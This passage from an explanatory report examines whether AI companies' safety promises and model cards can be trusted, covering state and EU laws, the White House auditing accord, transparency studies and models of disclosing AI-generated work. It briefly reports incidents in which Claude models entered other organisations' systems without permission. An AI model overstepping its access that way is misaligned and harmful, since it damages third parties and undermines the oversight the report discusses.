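Companies have also volunteered bad news. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber-risk rating, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. It also disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026 and started a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. In a pure cheap-talk model, nobody would make such admissions. But the owners of those systems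 might have discovered the intrusions anyway, so disclosing them first may also have been safer for Anthropic.

Investors may sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price, but they would need evidence of what happened inside the company, and the company holds most of it. Investors may also prefer a quick release to a careful one, so they may not want every safety promise kept.

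Safety promises are somewhat informative when staff, users or victims are likely to expose a breach. Whether a company keeps its promises to secure model weights and run safety tests depends much more on the consciences of the people in charge, unless someone outside the company has the right to check.

### Who checks the companies now?

By December 2026, several laws and one new agreement had given outsiders more access or made false statements riskier.

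| Check | Who sees what | Who pays the checker | Cost of a false statement | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public sees frameworks and safety reports; the state also receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The state, whose attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public sees safety protocols; a state office receives incident reports | No private checker; state officials do the work | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
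| European code of practice | EU officials see full frameworks and model reports; the public sees summaries at most | The EU pays its officials, and companies pay outside evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff see internal records and can report them to the authorities | The company, which pays its staff's salaries | A report can lead to the penalties above | In force in California and the EU |
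| White House Accord | An auditor and a board committee see the company's controls | The company | Nothing under the accord itself | Companies must hire auditors by 31 December |

### What California and New York can punish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a company complies with its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

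SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises binding but doesn't set how strict they must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, explains in Forlini's article that companies may write whatever rules they like as long as they follow them. If OpenAI had never promised risk tiers, the Midas Project could not have complained that they were missing. The law therefore gives companies a reason both to be honest about their frameworks and to write undemanding ones. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. In the example above, the law raises the penalty for a secret breach but adds little penalty for dropping a promise openly.

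The fines are small for companies of this size. The full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A company that gained more than $1 million from each false statement could treat the fine as a business expense. Bad publicity and the prospect of being fined for several violations at once might deter it more.

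California's government also has few ways to discover a lie. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although they have to keep the complete versions for five years. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The Midas Project could compare two public documents and complain to the press, but it couldn't demand OpenAI's test logs. Its accusation remains unproven unless the attorney general sues and wins.

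New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. A specialised office might notice more than an attorney general with many other duties, but the law has not taken effect yet, so nobody knows how closely the office will monitor developers.

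Congress could also override both laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws, which Congress had not enacted when AGORA collected the document in July. Federal policy has also been hard to predict. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* that President Trump signed an order on AI oversight in June, less than two weeks after postponing the signing ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy.

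### What European officials see

The European code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the safety chapter, companies send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each of their most capable models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a hypothetical developer might write. It covers the qualifications and resources of the people who test models, the measures that protect the model, monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, and who in the company is responsible for each risk. Officials can therefore read about security measures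 that would be unwise to publish, so companies lose the best excuse for silence that Wang and colleagues had to allow for.

Companies that follow the code must usually bring in independent evaluators, whom they choose and pay. They can go without if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find anyone qualified. If "similar" turns out to be as flexible a term as "experimental", many models could avoid outside testing.

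The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue risks up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The fines also cover incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information, even if those answers are private. But if officials uncovered only one false statement in 100, this developer's expected fine for each false statement would be at most $3 million.

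### Employees who can report a breach

An employee may know that a company skipped a test or left its weights poorly protected. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on severe safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. In the EU, whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

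Small changes in employees' willingness to speak can greatly change the chance that a false safety report is exposed. Suppose 20 people know about a false report, and each has a 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one does rises to 88%. These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, colleagues may persuade each other to stay quiet, or one person speaking up may encourage others.

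A company can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. If only three employees know and each has a 10% chance of revealing the information, the chance of discovery is about 27%. California's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees responsible for managing severe risks and doesn't extend to every contractor, so it leaves out many people who might learn something by accident. A whistleblower who wins a case against an employer may still struggle to find another job in a small industry.

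However, of these checkers, only staff see the work as it happens. They can report that the company never ran a particular test, which readers of its safety report and auditors checking its logs could not easily notice.

### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, is the newest check on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

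1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour in training and in use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

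Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is staying with self-regulation.

In early December, the signatories set deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it owns.

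The wording is weaker for the board committees, which companies "will aim" to convene by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before any examination has begun.

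The accord is still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which assigned nobody to monitor them. An auditor can inspect security details that a company can't sensibly publish, such as who has access to the weights and whether copying them sets off an alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for such audits, argues that auditors should look at the whole organisation, including how it uses unreleased models, protects information and makes safety decisions. Promises in these areas are mostly the ones that Wang and colleagues had the most trouble scoring.

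How much an audit reveals depends on the auditor's access and strictness. Suppose 60% of companies protect their model weights properly. If a strict auditor passes all of them and one in ten of the others, 94% of the companies that pass deserve it. If a lenient auditor passes all of them and eight in ten of the others, only 65% deserve it, which is little better than the 60% readers would expect without an audit. The two certificates could look identical, so readers may not be able to tell which kind of audit a company passed.

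*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard assurance levels so that readers would know what each audit can and can't establish. It recommends the lowest, AAL-1, as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also calls for credible oversight of the auditors.

The accord doesn't settle these questions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still fair. Each AI company chooses and pays its auditor, as organic farms choose and pay their certifiers. The Department of Agriculture can take away a lenient certifier's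 approval, but the accord has no equivalent body for AI auditors.

The December commitments also do not require companies to publish what their auditors find. A company could announce that it had passed an audit and share the criticisms only with its board. The accord has no fine for a false announcement. General laws against deceiving customers and investors could still apply, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, helps to lead the government's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but companies cannot tell from this warning what the penalty would be.

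The government could check models itself, although its independence is in doubt. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence the centre, a good result might reflect a company's relations with the White House as well as the safety of its model.

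AI companies could also share a checker. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerages fund and generally have to join. A similar body for AI would still be funded by the companies it inspects, but if membership were compulsory, a company that disliked a strict inspector couldn't hire a different one. Common rules would also make promises easier to keep, because a company that delayed a dangerous model would have less reason to fear that a rival would release one first.

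## How much can a reader learn from a model card?

The companies that signed the White House accord don't have to publish what their auditors find, so customers still learn about a model mainly from its developer, usually through a model card. Some developers instead publish a longer system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model.

### What model cards were for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model they release. They were responding to cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Developers had published little about how well their models worked for different people, so errors came to light only after they had harmed users.

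The proposed card has nine sections. The first two identify the model and explain what people should and shouldn't use it for. The next five cover the factors that might change the results (such as age or lighting), the measures used, the test data, the training data, and the results for each group of people. The last two cover ethical questions and remaining caveats. One of the two example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its results by group showed that the model wrongly detected smiles on older men far more often than on other people.

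Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading results. They also let developers keep training data secret, and their other example card lists most of its training data as proprietary.

### Which claims can a reader rerun?

| Claim in a card | What a reader needs to check it | Can an outsider check it? |
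|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark, for a model anyone can download | The prompts, settings and scoring method | Yes |
| Score on a public benchmark, for a model on the company's servers | The same, plus access to the version tested | Yes, until the company changes or withdraws that version |
| "The model had not seen the test questions" | The training data | Only if the developer releases the data |
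| Result of an internal danger test | The test and the model as it was before release | Usually not |
| Description of the training data | The data or the company's records | Usually not |

To repeat a result, a reader needs more than a score and the name of the benchmark (a standard set of test questions). *EvalCards* (2025) recommends that developers also report how they prompted the model and scored its answers, and make the prompts available. If a model accepts both pictures and text, readers need to know whether the test used both.

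Developers rarely provide all this. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' entries included 0.0%. The data come from a shared repository, so some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them from the original report.

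Outsiders also rarely repeat a test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

Suppose a card reports a score of 90% and an outsider gets 83%. The developer may have exaggerated, or may have used better prompts. Readers can't tell which without the test settings, so a developer can publish a false score more safely by leaving them out.

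### What developers leave blank

The largest count of model cards covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of its 74,970 models in October 2022. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were fuller, but fewer than half had a section on evaluation or limitations.

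These figures show only whether a section existed, because the researchers searched for keywords and did not check the contents. Software automatically generated about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact, which suggests that developers report more when it takes no effort.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller, more recent study, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% described the model's design, its evaluation measures and the computing power it needed. About 60% mentioned uses the model wasn't meant for, and about 20% covered how to interpret its workings.

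For the largest developers, the best evidence is an index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. It counts everything a company makes public, including information outside the model card. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

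Companies were least open about the size and contents of their training data, where they averaged 15% of the available points. They averaged 25% on how people use their models and 26% on computing power. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Their reporting on tests was uneven:

| What the company published | Companies out of 13 |
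|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 1 |
| Results showing how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row matters for every capability score because a model that saw the test questions in training may have memorised the answers. Somebody who reruns the benchmark would then get the same high score and could mistake it for confirmation of the model's ability.

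The average score in the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 17-point fall doesn't measure the change in how much companies disclosed, because the 2025 edition added 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the revised ones stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation".

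There are some signs that companies really are disclosing less. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still ranked third in the index.

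### How a true card can mislead

In 2017 Jigsaw, a technology company owned by Google's parent, developed a model that rates how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. Some users of the first version found that it handled words such as "gay" badly. Mitchell and colleagues later tested the first and fifth versions by putting different identity terms into the same template sentences. The first version was poor at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones when they contained "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". Jigsaw had worked on the problem by the fifth version, which gave much more even results across the terms.

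A single score for all comments could have been accurate and still hidden this fault. If 2% of comments contain one of these words, and a model judges 60% of them correctly and 95% of all others, its overall accuracy is 94.3%. A developer who put that number in a model card would be telling the truth, but the card would badly mislead a forum for gay users about how the model would work there.

Jigsaw's team reported the fault that users had found and described how it had improved the model. But Liang and colleagues found that the evaluation sections of model cards tended to give results for a whole test set, which can hide errors that affect particular groups.

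Developers can also mislead by running many tests and publishing the best results. Suppose two models are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any benchmark. If one developer had to name ten benchmarks in advance, its model would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning all ten. If the developer can run 20 and publish any ten, it has a 59% chance of finding ten wins. Each score in the card would be correct, and a reader who reran all ten benchmarks would confirm them.

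### An experiment with bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested whether customers benefit from information that is true but incomplete. They recruited 330 people online. Each participant decided whether ten pictures showed skin cancer, whether to approve ten loans, and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each of these 30 decisions, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10, for every correct answer.

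Good systems were right 90% of the time. The bad ones, which the researchers called lemons after Akerlof's used cars, were right 15% of the time. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. Participants weren't told the number, but they knew it stayed the same. After each decision, they learned whether the answer was right and then got a new pool, so they couldn't find one good system and stick with it.

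The groups also differed in what they could see:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy in earlier testing. This was about 90% for every good system and for a third of the lemons, and about 65% for the other lemons.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the training data, which identified every lemon. The researchers tested this only with nine lemons.

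The no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups had 50 people each, and the full-disclosure group had 30. The accuracy label worked much like a good benchmark score in a model card. It was true, but some systems that had it were still lemons, because their poor training data made them fail on new cases.

| | Three lemons | Six lemons | Nine lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | 68% | 45% | 23% |
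| Chance that a system with a high accuracy label is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions delegated, with no or partial disclosure | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Reduction in the odds of choosing a lemon, with partial disclosure | 91% | 60% | 55% |
| Extra coins per ten decisions, with partial disclosure | 36.4 | 23.8 | 8.0 (not significant) |

The researchers expected people to delegate more when they knew more, but partial disclosure did not significantly change how often they delegated. It did help them choose better systems when they delegated, which added about 1.2 correct answers in ten with three lemons and about 0.8 with six. With nine lemons, even a system with a high label was probably a lemon, so participants would have done better to ignore the AI systems.

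People learned little from experience, even with feedback after every decision. Those without labels overestimated how common lemons were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. As a result, they delegated too little in the first case and too much when lemons were common.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. Participants could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could expect to earn by always delegating to a good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

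### Would real buyers do as well?

The experiment shows that people can use a simple, true label well, even if it leaves out something important. Real model cards are harder to use. Participants saw one number next to each system when they chose, whereas a card may contain dozens of scores that the developer picked. Participants also knew how often a lemon would have a high label, but no real buyer knows how often a lemon gets high benchmark scores.

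Unlike the participants, who faced a new pool every time, real buyers can try a model for weeks and keep it if it works. Few real products are as bad as the experiment's lemons, which did much worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, so avoiding a typical poor model probably helps real buyers less than avoiding a lemon helped participants.

The biggest difference is that the study had no sellers who could lie or stay silent. In the pool with six lemons, four had a low-accuracy label. If the sellers of two of those had falsely claimed high accuracy, a system with a high-accuracy label would have been right only 52.5% of the time. The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that people get about 55% of such questions right by themselves, so delegating would no longer have been worthwhile. If all four sellers had lied, buyers would have learned nothing from the label.

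If the four sellers could only leave the label blank, buyers who treated a blank as a warning would have done just as well as in the experiment. But receivers in Jin and colleagues' game trusted blank messages too much, even though they had more reason to be suspicious than most readers of model cards.

### Proof or cheap talk?

Benchmark scores for downloadable models are close to proof if the developer publishes the settings, because others can rerun the benchmark and easily expose a false score. A developer with a good score also has a strong reason to publish it. In theory, this part of the card should unravel, meaning that readers assume the worst about anything left out, so developers with mediocre scores publish them too.

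The best evidence that readers don't penalize omissions is that developers leave out their test settings, even though nearly all of them publish the scores. Developers know which prompts and settings they used, and publishing them usually takes little effort. If readers penalized the omission, developers with sound results would quickly add the settings to stand out, so readers apparently accept a score without them.

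False claims about training data and internal danger tests are harder to catch, although laws such as California's now punish some false statements about risk. A developer whose training data contained no test questions could say so, but readers could not check the claim, and a less careful competitor could say the same. This may be why none of the 13 companies reported the overlap between training data and test questions, and a reader can infer very little from the omission.

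Some blanks have other explanations. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to say nothing about training data, whatever its quality, as in the theoretical models where disclosure is costly. A company may also have shared the information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, notes that developers increasingly do this, while their public reporting remains uneven.

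Other information is missing only because nobody has pressed the company for it. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence about the protection of model weights at 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described how they protected their weights, partly because the index had led some of them to publish new information. The two samples differ, but they suggest that secrecy about security was often unnecessary. After the researchers sent companies their first scores in 2025, the companies clarified and disclosed enough to raise the average score by almost ten points.

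### Do buyers penalise blanks?

Liang and colleagues tested whether users prefer models with fuller documentation. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared the models' weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the other 26 models rose by 2.2%, almost the same as in the comparison group. Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after this larger batch's cards went up, which may have hidden an effect. Still, the results are too mixed to show that users reliably prefer models with fuller cards. They also don't show whether users would avoid a model because its card lacked a particular test.

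Business customers seem to care more about disclosure than consumers do. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers averaged 23. A bank that builds a model into its own service takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data and tests. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Smaller developers such as Writer and AI21 Labs may also have fewer secrets worth protecting than the market leaders.

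Any penalty for leaving out information is too weak to make the largest developers disclose it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46, placing them between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

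## How much checking makes honesty pay?

Customers seldom punish a developer for what its model card leaves out, so pressure for honest disclosure may have to come from a platform, publisher or regulator that checks for false claims and penalises them. How much it has to check depends on the size of the penalty and on how much people lose by telling the truth. Wu and colleagues combine these factors in a model of creators on a content platform.

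### The creator's choice

In the model, work made by a person is worth 1 to viewers. AI-made work is worth *v* if viewers don't know that AI made it. Four other quantities determine whether a creator who used AI admits it:

- *f* is the share of its value that the work keeps once it carries an AI label.
- *β* is the chance that the platform detects hidden AI use.
- *k* is a further discount for creators whom the platform catches. If *k* is 0.8, their work keeps 80% of its already reduced value.
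- *p* is the platform's penalty, such as removing the work or cutting off its income, on the same scale as *v*.

In the simpler inequality *β*(*p* + *k*) < *f*, *f* and *k* were amounts lost. Here they are shares kept, so a high *f* means that a discloser loses little.

A creator who discloses AI use gets *fv*. One who hides it gets *fkv* − *p* if the platform notices and the full *v* if it doesn't. Production costs and the platform's commission rate are the same either way, so they don't affect the choice. Disclosure pays when

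*fv* ≥ *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*

Solving for *f* gives the cutoff above which AI users disclose:

*f*\* = [(1 − *β*)*v* − *βp*] / [*v*(1 − *βk*)]

Suppose *v* is 1, *k* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6. Without a penalty, the cutoff is 0.4/0.52, so creators disclose only if they would keep at least 77% of their work's value. A creator who would keep 70% gets 0.70 by disclosing. Hiding AI use brings 1 four times in ten and 0.56 six times in ten, an average of about 0.74, so this creator hides it. A penalty of about 23% of the work's value lowers the cutoff to 50%.

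| Chance of detection (*β*) | Cutoff without a penalty | Penalty that lowers the cutoff to 50% | Penalty that makes every AI user disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% | None needed | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 4.4 | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

Halving the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.3 more than quadruples the penalty needed for a 50% cutoff. This is because detection also stops the creator from collecting the full price, so when detection is less likely, the penalty has to make up for that lost deterrent too. If the chance of detection is zero, only a dislike of lying can keep creators honest.

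Wu and colleagues assume that *β* is above one half, so the bottom three rows apply their formula outside the range they studied. Their assumption suits a tool that has to classify every work as human or AI, since random guessing would be right half the time. But the chance of catching a particular creator can be much lower. A marketplace that checks one listing in eight, with a tool that catches 80% of AI use, has a *β* of 0.1. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examines 18 social media platforms that have principles on disclosing and labelling AI content, and concludes that enforcement relies largely on the platforms' ability to recognise it.

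A platform can also encourage honesty by reducing the loss from disclosure. If *f* is about 0.8, as the 16–20% losses of trust in experiments suggest, a *β* of 0.56 is enough without any penalty. *How to Disclose?* recommends that crowdfunding platforms offer guidance or templates to help creators follow the rules while preserving trust. If this help raises *f*, the platform can do less checking.

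### What happens as AI improves

Creators who would lose a lot from an AI label can also work by hand, so the platform needs a smaller penalty. Wu and colleagues illustrate their model with a *β* of 0.6, a *k* of 0.8, a commission of 30% and a production cost of 0.5 for human work. They assume that creators' values of *f* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If AI halves the production cost and its work is as good as a person's, creators with an *f* below about 0.64 earn more by working by hand than by disclosing AI use. The platform only has to persuade the others to disclose, and a penalty of 0.11 is enough.

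As AI work becomes more valuable, the market goes through three phases. With the same numbers, the formulas give these boundaries:

| Value of AI work (human work = 1) | What creators do | Platform's best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 to 1.3 | Work by hand or disclose AI use | Up to 0.31, enough to prevent hiding |
| 1.3 to 1.88 | Work by hand, hide AI use or disclose it | 0.31, which leaves some hiding |
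| Above 1.88 | Hide AI use or disclose it | 0 |

In the first phase, every label is honest. In the second, some creators hide their AI use, and the platform tolerates this because a penalty high enough to stop them would also discourage valuable AI work. When AI work is worth 1.5, for example, 32% of creators work by hand, 21% hide their AI use and 47% disclose it. In the third phase, nobody works by hand, and 77% of creators hide their AI use. The platform still labels the AI work it detects but doesn't punish anyone for failing to disclose it.

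These boundaries depend heavily on the chosen numbers and shouldn't be read as forecasts. They also rest on the assumption that human and AI work are substitutes that differ only in quality, cost and the effect of a label. A customer who wants a portrait because a person spent two days drawing it may have a very low *f* for any AI portrait, however good it looks.

### Why platforms may not want more honesty

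The platform earns a commission on creators' earnings, including the extra that viewers pay for AI work they believe a person made, so exposing such work reduces its own income. Wu and colleagues find that, from the second phase onwards, more accurate detection lowers the profit of a platform with a disclosure rule. Such a platform would then have little commercial reason to buy a better detector, even if its users wanted one.

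The platform may not want a disclosure rule. In the example where AI halves costs, a rule increases the platform's profit only until AI work is worth about 1.36 times as much as human work. Above that, the platform would rather label what its detector finds without requiring creators to disclose anything. The last two phases would therefore mostly occur where a law imposed the rule. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and two other platforms don't require users to disclose AI use but say they detect and label it themselves.

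Creators as a group also earn less under a disclosure rule. When AI work is worth 1 in the example, their total profit falls by about 11%. Without the rule, the detector misses 40% of AI works. These missed works sell at full value and make up 24% of everything on the platform. No AI work is hidden under the rule, so part of what creators lose is money that viewers had been paying by mistake.

The fall in profit also depends on the generous assumption that viewers pay full value for unlabelled work no matter how much of it AI made. In Akerlof's market, buyers who know that fakes are common pay less for everything. If viewers did the same, the illustrator would gain from a rule that removed hidden AI work, because buyers could trust unlabelled portraits again. If that gain were large enough, creators' total profit would rise.

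Wu and colleagues also find that a disclosure rule lowers the average quality of work on the platform once AI is better than people, unless everybody uses AI anyway. But they measure quality without regard to who made the work, so replacing all the illustrator's portraits with slightly better generated ones would count as an improvement even if her customers felt cheated. A regulator who cared about those customers would choose a stricter penalty than the platform would.

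### Fewer checks and bigger penalties

Checking costs money, while announcing a bigger penalty costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the economic argument for relying on penalties to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. If the chance of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that chance. For example, an act that does harm of 1 and is detected one time in ten should carry a fine of 10. If the authorities can also choose how much to check, they save money by setting the fine as high as possible and checking less.

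Polinsky and Shavell describe several limits to relying on large penalties, and most of them apply to hidden AI use. People can't pay more than they have. When *β* is 0.1, a marketplace needs a penalty worth 4.4 portraits just to lower the cutoff to 50%, but a seller who can abandon an account and open another loses very little. People also consider very high penalties unfair for minor offences, and many would see an undeclared AI-written paragraph as minor.

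Uniform penalties can also lead to bigger lies. If a journal bans authors for any undeclared AI use, an author who has already hidden some AI editing has no further reason to admit that AI also generated the data. To discourage the more harmful lie, the journal has to punish it more severely or be more likely to detect it.

Raising the penalty can reduce the chance of punishment. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that when courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, they convict less often as the penalty rises, so the maximum penalty may encourage crime. An awards committee might similarly hesitate to end a writer's career over uncertain evidence. Suppose it doubles the penalty from 0.5 to 1, and the chance that it punishes hidden AI use falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected penalty is still 0.3, but more liars keep the full value of their work.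 With *v* at 1 and *k* at 0.8, the cutoff rises from 19% to 53%, so the harsher rule produces fewer honest disclosures.

A discount for people who come forward can make enforcement cheaper without weakening it much. Polinsky and Shavell suggest setting the penalty for self-reporting just below the expected penalty for staying silent. With a penalty of 4.4 and a detection chance of 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.44, so a charge slightly below that would encourage liars to confess. For AI use, the charge would have to be lower still, because a work also loses value when a confession leads to it being labelled. The discount would also help authors who remember only after publication that a chatbot wrote part of the text.

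### When the accused is innocent

Wu and colleagues assume that their detector is equally accurate for human and AI work, so at a *β* of 0.6 it flags 40% of human-made works as AI. These false flags do no harm in the model because every wrongly accused creator appeals successfully at no cost.

That assumption matters a great deal. In the numerical example, a creator who works by hand receives 0.7 after commission and spends 0.5 on production, for a profit of 0.2. If an appeal cost 0.5, as much as making the work, a 40% chance of needing one would eliminate the expected profit. Creators could avoid that risk by falsely declaring AI use. This could be worthwhile where such a declaration has almost no downside, as seems to be the case for "AI polished the text" in machine-learning papers.

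Clearing an innocent person can be slow even when everybody cooperates. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days later, The Atlantic reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of his story. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes a month-long investigation in which the organisers interviewed those involved, compared drafts and timestamps, and found that he had spent 27 hours on the story. They upheld the award in November. Kundizeza, who had always denied using AI, told NPR that some people still believed the detector.

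The Caine Prize will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and from publishers who submit stories, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026).

The Atlantic defended its article partly by noting that the detector had rated all 25 previous winners as human. How much this supports the article depends on the detector's false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of human-written stories has about a 23% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 26 human-written stories. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance is 0.3%.

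### How many accusations are wrong?

Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 works with a tool that catches 80% of AI use and wrongly flags 1% of human work. The reliability of its accusations depends on how many of the works involved AI.

| Works that used AI | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 98 | 38% |

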